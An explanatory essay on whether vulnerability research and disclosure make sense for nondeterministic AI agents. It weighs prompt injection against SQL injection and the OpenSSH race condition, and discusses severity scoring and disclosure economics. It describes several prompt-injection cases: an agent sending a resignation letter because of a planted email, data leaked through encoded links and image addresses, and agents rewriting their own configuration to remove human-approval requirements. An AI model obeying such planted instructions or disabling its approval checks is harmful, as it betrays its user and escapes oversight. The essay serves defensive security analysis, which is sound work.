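# Is vulnerability research meaningful for stochastic AI agents?

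## What are security researchers looking for in an AI agent?

Vulnerability research is the search for weaknesses in software that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a machine or stop it working. Software companies employ people to do it, independent researchers do it for money or reputation, and over several decades the field has settled on a routine for handling what they find. AI agents, a newer target, are language models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An attack on an agent can therefore send an email or delete a file, whereas an attack on a plain chatbot only produces text. Agents are also stochastic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, so an attack may work once and fail later even though nobody has fixed anything. No known fix stops every malicious instruction. For these reasons, some security researchers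 conclude that hunting for individual flaws in agents achieves little.

### One agent, one task

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacks and repairs its own browser agent. In one example, a user about to go on holiday asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply.

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text, and often screenshots, and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, permissions and data. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop of code that queries the model, carries out the tool calls it produces and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it more broadly as the whole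 system that lets a model act as an agent, and adds that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together. The broader definition suits security better because permissions matter as much as the loop.

In outline, the job runs like this:

1. The harness assembles the input: the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model produces a plan and then a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the call opens the inbox.
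3. The harness checks the call against whatever rules it has, runs it under the user's login, and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model now has the user's words and the words of everyone who has recently written to the user in a single stretch of text. From that it produces the next call.
5. Before a consequential action, such as sending an email, the harness may stop and ask the user to confirm. Otherwise the loop goes round again until the job is done.

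In OpenAI's demonstration, one of the emails contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. An automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained by trial and error to find such messages, had planted them. The agent came across the instructions while working on the out-of-office reply and followed them. It resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply.

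A researcher can look for the fault in the model, which failed to keep the user's request apart from a stranger's text, or in the harness, which let an agent whose job was to send one automatic reply write to the chief executive. Faults in the harness are often ordinary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real agents, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its harness required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown machines, but mistakenly exempted one common network command. The attack still needed the model to act on planted text, but the gap in the approval list was a software error that an engineer can fix once and expect to stay fixed.

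### Why the same email gets a different response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write as:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

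T is the temperature, a setting that the model's operator can choose. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one scores a single point higher. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always as T approaches 0. A long task involves thousands of these draws, and an early one can change everything that follows.

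In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024) reported that a planted instruction failed on the first attempt but succeeded when Selvi repeated the identical input. A tester used to databases, which give the same answer to the same query, would have stopped after the failure and called the application safe. Selvi also warned that testers can mistake a failed attack for a successful one. A model may invent a reply that appears to reveal its hidden instructions, so the tester has to verify each apparent success.

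A model's answers can still vary at temperature 0, although that setting should remove the chance element. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's traffic can change the rounding in a user's answer. The AI company asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as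 "New York City". When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to complete a workload that normally took 26.

Other measurements suggest that the effect is common wherever models run on low-precision numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three small open models in a popular 16-bit format and changed only the batch size. By the twentieth token, 25% of the paired runs had diverged, compared with none in a 32-bit format. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the type and number of processors as well, again with sampling switched off. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across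 twelve set-ups. None of these experiments involved an attack, but the effect could presumably also change whether a model obeys or ignores a planted instruction when the choice is close.

Perfect repeatability would make attacks on an agent easier to demonstrate, but it would not make the agent secure. The attacker could still change a word in the email and set off a different computation.

Sampling and rounding make an agent stochastic in the strict sense. Two other sources of variation change the input or the system itself, and they can look the same from outside. One is the material the agent reads. New mail arrives and web pages change. Anthropic lists constantly shifting reference content among the difficulties of testing research agents. The agent's own actions also change its surroundings, so an early mistake can compound over later steps.

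The other is the vendor. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without public disclosure. The vendor might change the model itself, or the standing instructions, the filters, the available tools, or the rules that decide which model answers which request. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven of them also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version was answering chatbot users. A single model name can also cover many versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the identifier "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, so they were not silent, but a bug report that gives only the name does not identify which release was tested.

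In one such episode, in April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more flattering. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the change, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within about five days, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with altered instructions, and the old model again.

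Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token from each and comparing the token probabilities over time. They found 37 likely changes. Their method works only where a service reveals those probabilities, and it cannot distinguish retraining from a change of hardware.

Running an attack a hundred times gives a fair picture of the variation caused by sampling and rounding, but if the vendor swaps the model after the fiftieth run, the results mix two models. A useful report therefore has to record the date, the version as far as anyone can know it, the settings, and the pages the agent read.

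### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The planted email is an example of prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) defines this as instructions that a third party inserts into the data an AI model processes, to manipulate its output or harm the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The two can share techniques, but the victims differ. Prompt injection harms the person or organisation the agent works for, such as the employee who has just resigned, or a recruiter whose software approves a candidate because of hidden text in the CV. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they wanted and harms other people, such as the targets of a fraud the model helped plan.

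Prompt injection is the greater worry for agents with access to private data, since the attacker needs no account and only has to send the victim a message. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work email. An attacker sent a message with hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot for a summary, it searched for sensitive information, encoded it invisibly in a link and displayed the link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Both parts of the agent contributed, since the model acted on a stranger's text and the harness ran the searches without asking and displayed the link.

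Forbidding agents to take instructions from anything they read would severely limit what they can do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker, discovers that the entry depends on another one, and decides to summarise both. A tool's documentation also has to influence how the agent uses the tool. In their view, whether a new instruction is a helpful adjustment or an attack depends on its source and on how far it changes the task, and current agents cannot reliably identify the source.

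Training can make a model more likely to draw the line correctly, but it can't guarantee that the model will. Security engineers normally build on components that behave the same way every time, such as a processor feature that blocks code from running in memory set aside for data. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that blocks 99% of unauthorised requests is different, because an attacker can search for the 1% it lets through.

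### What normally happens to a software flaw

The field's standard vocabulary comes from software that behaves the same way every time. A good example is SQL injection, which many people have compared to prompt injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If an online shop's search box pastes whatever visitors type into an SQL command, a visitor who types the right mix of punctuation and commands can make the database treat part of the search text as an instruction and return the customer list.

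The weakness here is the mistake of building commands from untrusted text, which thousands of programs may share. The vulnerability is that mistake in this shop's software, where an attacker can reach it through the search box. An exploit is the input, or a program that sends it, that uses the vulnerability to steal records. The patch is the code change that removes the vulnerability. For SQL injection, the right patch is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

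Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database handles instructions and data separately, while a language model predicts the next token from a single stream containing both. Defences therefore have to impose a distinction that the model doesn't make itself. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises designers to limit what the surrounding software lets a model do when an injection succeeds.

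Suppose a researcher discovers the flaw in the shop's software and reports it privately to the company that makes the software, with steps to reproduce it. An engineer there follows the steps, sees the customer list appear and accepts the report. The flaw receives an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public system that numbers known vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Somebody scores its severity, usually from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs a login and how much damage would follow. The company writes a patch and its customers install it. The researcher then publishes the details or, if no patch has appeared, publishes them after an agreed delay, often 90 days. Telling the vendor first is known as coordinated disclosure. If the company runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports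 of flaws, the researcher is also paid. The order varies, and many flaws skip a step.

An engineer who applies the same routine to the resignation email may see the agent write a good out-of-office reply instead. The model also has no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI responded to the attacks it had found by training a new version of the model against them, strengthening the safeguards around it, and sending the new version to every Atlas user. In the same account, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Which steps of the routine still work when behaviour varies from run to run and no patch is final?

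## Is a flaw that works only some of the time a vulnerability?

Handling an ordinary flaw depends on an engineer repeating the researcher's steps and seeing the same failure. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on a personal blog, blames this dependence for the trouble companies have writing bounty rules for AI features. The usual rules assume a product whose specified behaviour is deterministic, such as a login page that either checks a password correctly or doesn't. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, makes a similar complaint about security test suites. NVISO still thinks AI systems are worth testing, and its post opens a series on how to do it.

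The argument from randomness goes further. Roughly, it is that a vulnerability is a defect, and a defect produces the same failure whenever someone recreates the conditions. An agent that resigned on its user's behalf in the morning may read the same email that afternoon and write a good holiday reply. On this view, since nothing changed in between, the failure was bad luck, and a researcher who reports it gives the vendor nothing to repair.

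This description of agents is accurate enough, but the definition of a vulnerability is too narrow, because it would also exclude some of the most serious flaws in conventional software.

### Ten thousand tries at OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. By default, anyone who connects has 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts whatever the server program is doing and runs clean-up code, which writes to a log, among other things. On many Linux systems, writing to the log involves claiming and releasing memory. If the alarm goes off while the program is updating its record of which memory is free, the clean-up code works from a half-finished record. An attacker who has filled the right part of memory beforehand can then take full control of the machine without logging in. Programmers call this a race condition because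 the result depends on the timing of events.

Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), the security company's advisory announcing the flaw as CVE-2024-6387, puts the average at about 10,000 tries. The test server ran 32-bit Debian Linux and accepted 100 connections every 120 seconds, so 10,000 tries took three to four hours. The attacker also had to guess where a library sat in memory and was right about half the time, which raised the average to six to eight hours. Qualys ran these tests on virtual machines over a mostly stable network link, and had not finished an attack on 64-bit systems, where the guessing is much harder.

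Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) described an attack that failed thousands of times for every success, and counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers exposed to the internet. Linux distributions including Ubuntu and Debian were sending out patches on the morning of the announcement, according to the technology news site The Stack, even though the argument from randomness implies that so many failures should have weakened the report.

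The success rate depended on the attacker's skill as well as on the flaw. On a much older version of OpenSSH, Qualys at first never hit the right moment. The team then gave each connection 24 chances instead of one and succeeded after about a month. Better timing cut the average time to success to about a week, with the same faulty code.

While Qualys was working on the 64-bit attack, its researchers noticed an entry in OpenSSH's public bug tracker about the server freezing in its alarm code. They realised that the same flaw was causing the freeze, although the person who reported it had not recognised that attackers could exploit it. The researchers put their unfinished work aside and contacted the developers immediately. An engineer who treated intermittent failures as noise might have closed that entry.

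In a case like this, the cause is the same every time. In October 2020 an edit accidentally removed a safeguard, and from then on every affected copy contained the same unsafe code, whether or not anyone had attacked it. An earlier form of the flaw has had a CVE identifier since 2006, although as far as Qualys knows, nobody had ever exploited it successfully.

A defender of the argument could answer that developers fixed OpenSSH by restoring a safeguard, and that an agent has no comparable safeguard to restore. That is a good reason to doubt that vendors can patch agents cleanly, but it has little to do with chance, since a random flaw can be easy to patch, as this one was, and a perfectly repeatable flaw can be very hard to patch.

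### How severity scores allow for luck

An unreliable attack lowered a flaw's severity score but did not disqualify the flaw, even in the first version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces the usual 0-to-10 score. *Attack Complexity*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, preserves the wording of successive versions. In version 1, a flaw had high "access complexity" if an attack needed special conditions, and the first example was a race condition. The low value required that the system be "always exploitable". By version 3, low meant that an attacker could expect "repeatable success", and high meant that success depended on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

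FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, has since divided the question in two. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), Attack Complexity covers security measures that the attacker has to get around, such as the shuffled memory layout that Qualys had to guess, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A separate item, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally from the way a system runs. Its value is "Present" if the attacker has to win a race, and FIRST notes that the attack may then need several launches against a single target. Even the other value, "None", doesn't require perfect reliability. CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements* defines it to mean that the attacker can expect to succeed "under all or most instances of the vulnerability".

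The OpenSSH flaw scored high under both recent versions of CVSS. Praetorian's *OpenSSH sshd Signal-Handler Race ("regreSSHion")*, an entry in the security company's vulnerability list, gives it 8.1 under version 3.1, with attack complexity set to high. The same formula with low complexity and no other change gives 9.8, so the high complexity lowered the score by 1.7 points. The Stack reported a score of 9.2 under version 4.0. The security company Checkmarx uses the flaw as a worked example of version 4.0 and sets Attack Requirements to "Present".

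CVSS records luck coarsely. An attack that works on every second try gets the same value as one that needs 10,000 tries. A planted email that works on one run in a hundred would seem to qualify as "Present", since the attacker doesn't control how the model samples its tokens, but a customer couldn't tell from that label how often the attack would work. Still, CVSS shows that the security profession doesn't require an attack to work every time.

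### One per cent of 10,000 agents

Low odds matter less to an attacker who has many targets. Suppose a planted email takes over an agent 1% of the time, and an attacker sends it to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail. With n targets and a probability p of success against each, the expected number of compromises is:

n × p = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

If the email is sent to 10,000 agents and has an independent 1% chance of working on each, the mean number of victims is 100 and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), or about 10, so the attacker can expect between 80 and 120 victims. The chance that the email fails everywhere is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴, even though any one user's agent would probably be fine.

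The agents may not fail independently, because one vendor's agents tend to share a model and a harness. This wouldn't change the expected number of agents taken over, but it would change who is harmed and when. The same 100 people might fall victim every time because they have all switched off the confirmation step. Or the email might fail against everybody on 99 days out of 100, then take over all 10,000 agents on the remaining day, after a change to the model. Both patterns average 1%, but they would require quite different responses from the vendor.

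An attacker who tries an exploit with a one in 10,000 chance of success on 10,000 agents would expect one victim and, if the outcomes are independent, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. An attacker who can try the same agent repeatedly has even better odds.

### Randomness is one thing and susceptibility another

An agent samples each token at random, but the probabilities are a property of the system. A casino inspector can show that a die is loaded without predicting the next roll. Similarly, an agent that obeys a stranger's email on 1% of runs is susceptible to doing so on every run, and security researchers are looking for that susceptibility.

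Some of the randomness is also optional. Answers vary at temperature 0 because of how the software divides the work, not because a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, as engineers often say. Thinking Machines tested the engineers' explanation by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one processor, and got exactly the same digits every time. When a server is handling many requests, the software can give each core a whole sum to add up. When there are only a few requests, most of the cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which changes the rounding. To show how much grouping can matter, Thinking Machines added up eight numbers that should total exactly zero, shuffling them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

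The system is deterministic for the server's operator, who sees every request, because the same set of requests produces the same set of answers. A single user sees only their own request and cannot know what else the server is processing. An attacker is a little like someone racing OpenSSH's alarm, because the outcome depends on events the attacker can't see or fully control.

To remove the effect, Thinking Machines had to rewrite three kinds of operation in the model, all of which involve long sums. Rewriting one of them, matrix multiplication, reduced its speed by about 20%. In its post, the company rejects as "defeatism" the habit of dismissing small numerical differences because AI systems are already probabilistic.

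If a vendor adopted this method, set the temperature to 0 and froze the model and harness, the agent would always take the same action for a given input. It would be secure against prompt injection only if no message an outsider could send led to a harmful action, and repeatability has no bearing on that. For example, a database gives the same response to the same SQL command every time, but SQL injection still works on databases very reliably.

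The phrase "works 1% of the time" has two meanings. It can mean that one particular email succeeds on 1% of runs, or that 1% of the emails an attacker might write succeed whenever the agent reads them. Making the agent deterministic removes only the first kind of chance. If ten wordings out of a thousand worked on the deterministic agent, an attacker with an account on the same service could find them through private testing and send only those.

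The attacker would also still be uncertain, because the model reads the planted email together with the user's request and the rest of the inbox, which differ from person to person. A wording that worked in the attacker's tests might work on only some victims. From outside, that would look much like the random agent in the earlier calculation.

### Thacker and Miessler on the word "vulnerability"

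If researchers find susceptibility, people still disagree about whether that alone is a vulnerability. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker, who hunts for bugs in AI products, argues that it usually isn't. Thacker accepts that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but estimates, without having counted cases, that it is a delivery mechanism about 95% of the time. In Thacker's view, the real bug is whatever the application lets the model do after an injection succeeds.

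Thacker's examples all concern an application that lets people chat with their email. In the first, a hostile message gets the model to put a picture in its summary, with the user's private data in the picture's web address. The browser fetches the picture automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. In the second, the model emails the summary to the attacker. In the third, it visits a web page whose address contains the data. The injection is much the same each time, but the fixes differ. The application should stop loading pictures from unapproved sites in the first case, ask the user before sending mail in the second, and fetch only addresses the user supplied in the third. Thacker complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection".

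The argument from randomness is weaker for the faults Thacker identifies, because they are repeatable. If the application loads pictures from anywhere, it does so every time. An engineer can put a test picture into a summary by hand and watch the data leave, without waiting for the model to obey a hostile email. In these cases the vendor has a defect in the harness that it can reproduce and repair.

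Microsoft (2025) uses nearly the same criterion. It counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. Influence alone isn't enough, because developers put text into a model's input to influence the output. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a security researcher's blog post, goes further and treats injections as demonstrations of a design choice, with nothing to patch.

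Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler disagreed. *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025) compares an application built on a language model to the Pope, whose work involves walking through crowds. The model corresponds to the Pope's body, the exposed component. Being close to thousands of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even after the Vatican has accepted the risk, and an application that has to read human language is in the same position. Miessler adds that nobody calls SQL injection a mere delivery mechanism. SQL injection, which Miessler sees as the same confusion of commands with data, has its own entry, number 89, in the industry's catalogue of weaknesses.

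The comparison with SQL supports Miessler less than it first seems to. The Common Weakness Enumeration catalogues types of mistake, while the flaw in one shop's search box has its own record elsewhere. By the same usage, the model's failure to separate instructions from data is the weakness, and the vulnerability is that a particular email assistant will send a user's messages to strangers, which is close to Thacker's position. David C does call prompt injection a class of vulnerability, but prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually correct a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

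In practice, Thacker and Miessler hold similar positions. Miessler agrees that bug bounty programmes may need researchers to demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, since they exist to deal with specific problems. Thacker wants developers to change the application instead of relying on warnings added to the model's instructions. Those warnings help, but attackers can usually get round them.

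Miessler's better argument is that once a company decides the exposure is simply how language models work, people stop looking for alternatives. If the Pope's closeness to the crowd still counts as a vulnerability, someone might suggest a body double. For agents, Miessler mentions signed instructions and hardware separation as possible directions. Miessler also reports asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a solution was close, and says Altman thought it would take a fundamental advance in computer science. A product team can reasonably file its bugs under Thacker's headings, but someone also has to track the underlying weakness, or nobody will work on it.

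### When the guard is probabilistic

Thacker's fixes work because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the part of a system whose correct behaviour everything else relies on. It normally consists of hardware, the core of the operating system, and reference monitors, which are programs that check each request for access. Christodorescu and colleagues define it as something the attacker cannot influence. A harness that lets the model decide whose instructions to follow makes the model part of the trusted computing base, even though the model reads text that an attacker may have written.

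A single successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. Engineers can sometimes formally verify that a conventional component enforces a rule in every case, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a language model. Training gives the model only a statistical tendency to follow the rule, and that tendency depends on the inputs and their context. Conventional processors have a discrete set of instructions with clear boundaries, whereas language models represent text as continuous numbers, which gives attackers efficient ways to search for wording that looks harmless but still causes a violation.

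The other loss is the ability to build further defences on top of an unreliable one. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a memory defence that relies on a processor feature which stops data from running as code only most of the time. They think provable defences on such a foundation may be impossible.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, disagrees with people who say a 99% defence is worth having because no security fix is perfect. Willison replies that parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection when programmers apply them correctly. If a programmer makes a mistake, a bug report leads to a correction that restores complete protection. Such fixes can be undone, as when OpenSSH's developers closed the hole in 2006 and accidentally reopened it in 2020, but for the fourteen years in between the safeguard did not depend on luck.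 A 99% defence still seems useful, though it is a poor one to rely on alone. If it blocked 99% of attacks that would otherwise always work, it would cut 10,000 expected compromises to 100.

Microsoft combines the two approaches. It marks outside text so the model can recognise it more easily and runs a classifier to detect injections, and it describes both defences as probabilistic. It also tries to design the surrounding software so that a successful injection does no harm. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Microsoft's software could leak data through an image's web address, the company blocked that route deterministically and took similar steps against others, including certain untrusted links. The model may still obey a hostile email, but the data can't leave that way. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise recommend checking a model's decisions against information from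 outside the model. They cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

David C passes on a rule for designers from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be able to do only what the stranger could do. It could not have sent the resignation letter, however the model responded. But an assistant under this rule also could not read a stranger's message and then act on it with the user's full powers, which is a large part of what people want from an assistant.

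Some products can't be protected by a check outside the model. Thacker's example is an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and flags events that deserve an alert. An attacker who can write to the logs may be able to make the model ignore a real intrusion. The harm is a missing alert, so the harness has no outgoing message to block and no action for a user to approve. A person could review every log entry, but then the company would have little use for the analyst. Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability in such a case. He can suggest only that the company improve the instructions, filters and training, and accept the remaining risk. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate that risk.

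## If another prompt will always work, why report any?

A person can accept that prompt injection is a real weakness and still see no point in reporting examples of it. Michael Bargury, the security researcher who writes the mbgsec blog, made that case in an April 2025 essay. Vendors had begun asking researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would report a flaw in a web server. Bargury thought this was the wrong routine for the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

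1. Nobody can fix prompt injection, and whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do for an attacker who takes control of it.
2. Blocking one malicious prompt therefore protects few people, because another will turn up, often on the same day.
3. A vendor that calls the problem "fixed" gives its customers a false sense of security.
4. Private reporting also hides the risk from the people who have to live with it, and spares the vendor public scrutiny.

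Bargury concludes that researchers should demonstrate these attacks in public. Every vendor trades safety against power when it decides what its agent may do, and he thinks customers can't judge that tradeoff until someone vividly shows them what can go wrong.

Few people in the field dispute that a complete fix for prompt injection is out of reach for now. OpenAI compares the problem to online scams, which also never go away, and David C warns buyers about any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection. Fixing it has been difficult from the start. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* describes how the AI security company privately reported the weakness in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. There was no quick fix, and the weakness was still there months later.

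If a vendor only blocks the reported prompt, another will still work. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. But a vendor can do more with a report than block a prompt. OpenAI retrains its browser agent and studies the record of each attack for gaps in its monitoring and other safeguards. One prompt may then lead engineers to a weakness that many prompts exploit.

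Any false sense of security comes from the vendor's announcement. A vendor could say that it has blocked one example and made similar ones less likely to work, which would be true and wouldn't make anyone complacent.

### Prompts and malware samples

Bargury suggests treating malicious prompts like malware. A general-purpose operating system can run any program, including a harmful one, so malware is an inherent risk. When a new virus appears, defenders publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that other organisations can recognise and block exact copies. Nobody reports the virus privately to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability, or claims that blocking one hash has fixed malware.

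The comparison is a good argument against claiming success too early, though it is less helpful for deciding what to publish. A hash lets defenders recognise a file without giving anyone the file. But an attacker could change a malicious email's hash by moving a comma, so a researcher who wanted to warn people about variants would have to publish something close to the wording, which other attackers could use.

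Miessler's *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* quotes an argument that prompt injection attacks are unpatchable, that hardening a system against even 50,000 prompts would leave a nearly infinite number of variants, and that disclosing successful attacks therefore makes matters considerably worse. Bargury wants attacks published for the same reason, that nobody can fix the problem, so unfixability evidently doesn't settle the question by itself. Miessler replies to the argument that defenders benefit from knowing how real attacks work, and that controls can be worth having even if they are not foolproof.

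### How much research would this rule out?

People who call this work futile may mean that a single working prompt isn't worth a private report, that a programme which collects such prompts and marks them as fixed misleads the public, or that all research into flaws in agents is pointless. Bargury argues for the first two claims but rejects the third. He writes that vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and that disclosures should be "about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

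*The Summer of Johann*, Willison's commentary on a series of disclosures by Johann Rehberger in August 2025, describes a fault of this kind. Some attacks have the agent rewrite its own configuration so that dangerous tools no longer need human approval. They work because the agent can edit the file containing its own permissions, a fault that any prompt that takes control of the agent can exploit. Engineers can put that file out of the agent's reach without solving prompt injection. However, Willison found that vendors had left an alarming number of the disclosed problems unfixed.

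A researcher may need a working prompt to discover that the configuration file is exposed, and will almost certainly need one to convince the vendor. Bargury's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what a report should say than which experiments to run.

### Rescorla's sums

Security researchers had a version of this argument long before they began attacking language models. In 2004, Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether the effort that went into finding flaws in ordinary software was doing any measurable good.

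Publishing a flaw has a cost even when a patch comes with it, because attackers learn from the announcement and many users are slow to install the patch. Rescorla called the cost of the resulting break-ins C_pub. If attackers discover the flaw first, they exploit it quietly for a while, at an additional cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway. Now imagine a researcher who has just found a flaw and could keep silent. If p is the probability that an attacker will later find the same flaw, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

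p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the quiet period would cause a quarter as much damage as the public one, p must exceed 1/1.25, or 80%, for disclosure to do more good than harm.

Estimates of p vary widely. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* reports that RAND, an American think-tank, found that outsiders independently discovered only 5.7% of a set of secret flaws in a year. At a constant rate, the share would reach 44% after ten years. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, gives Heartbleed as a contrary example. This serious flaw in widely used encryption software went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

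Rescorla asked whether software runs out of flaws. If researchers are steadily depleting a small supply, they will often find the same flaws as attackers, and each removal matters, but if the supply is effectively unlimited, p is close to zero. Using a public database of vulnerabilities, Rescorla found no clear trend in the rate of discovery for particular versions of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Grouping flaws by the year they entered the software showed a clear decline only for 1999. On the reading most favourable to researchers, half of the flaws would be gone in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

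Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the damage later than now. If future losses are discounted at 3% a year, immediate disclosure is justified only if a flaw does about 12% more damage when attackers find it first than when researchers do. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large, because attacks tend to expose the flaw fairly quickly, and slow patching leaves machines vulnerable for months either way.

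Whelan (2004) responded to the paper on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, with a story about a man bailing out a sinking ship. Water keeps coming in, so the bailing has no "measurable effect", but he would be foolish to stop. The story is a fair objection to inferring too much from the lack of a measurable effect, but it doesn't address Rescorla's point that disclosure itself causes some harm.

Ariel Waissbein of Core Security raised another objection in a June 2004 mailing-list thread that shares the paper's title, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004). Waissbein argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes, builds a theory around them and finds conclusive solutions. SQL injection followed something like this course. According to David C, people first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults have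 since made it rare on websites. David C credits a decade of break-ins and data leaks for the improvement and fears that prompt injection will repeat the pattern.

Rescorla had allowed for Waissbein's kind of research. The paper's argument applies mainly to the routine publication of new examples of known types of flaw, and Rescorla thought that research into new types, or into automatic ways of finding flaws, might well be worthwhile. Bargury made much the same distinction 21 years later.

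Rescorla acknowledged that the calculation also changes if a vendor can repair a flaw quickly or without announcing it. Vendors of agents can often do both, because they run the model on their own servers. By the time OpenAI described its resignation-letter attack, every Atlas user already had the retrained model. When such an update works, C_pub is small and the case for telling the vendor is much stronger than it was for Windows NT. But retraining only makes an attack less likely to succeed, so publishing the details could still help attackers.

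### Sparse or dense?

Schneier framed the disagreement in terms of how common flaws are. If they are sparse, every one that researchers fix improves security. If they are plentiful, defenders and attackers will mostly find different flaws, so patching the ones defenders find makes little difference. Schneier thought they were plentiful, but noticed that some are much easier to find than others. A tool or coding practice that eliminates a whole class of easy ones can therefore greatly improve security.

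Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Flaws are sparse in programs that researchers study intensively, such as the Chrome browser, so finding them there helps. But there is an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep writing more.

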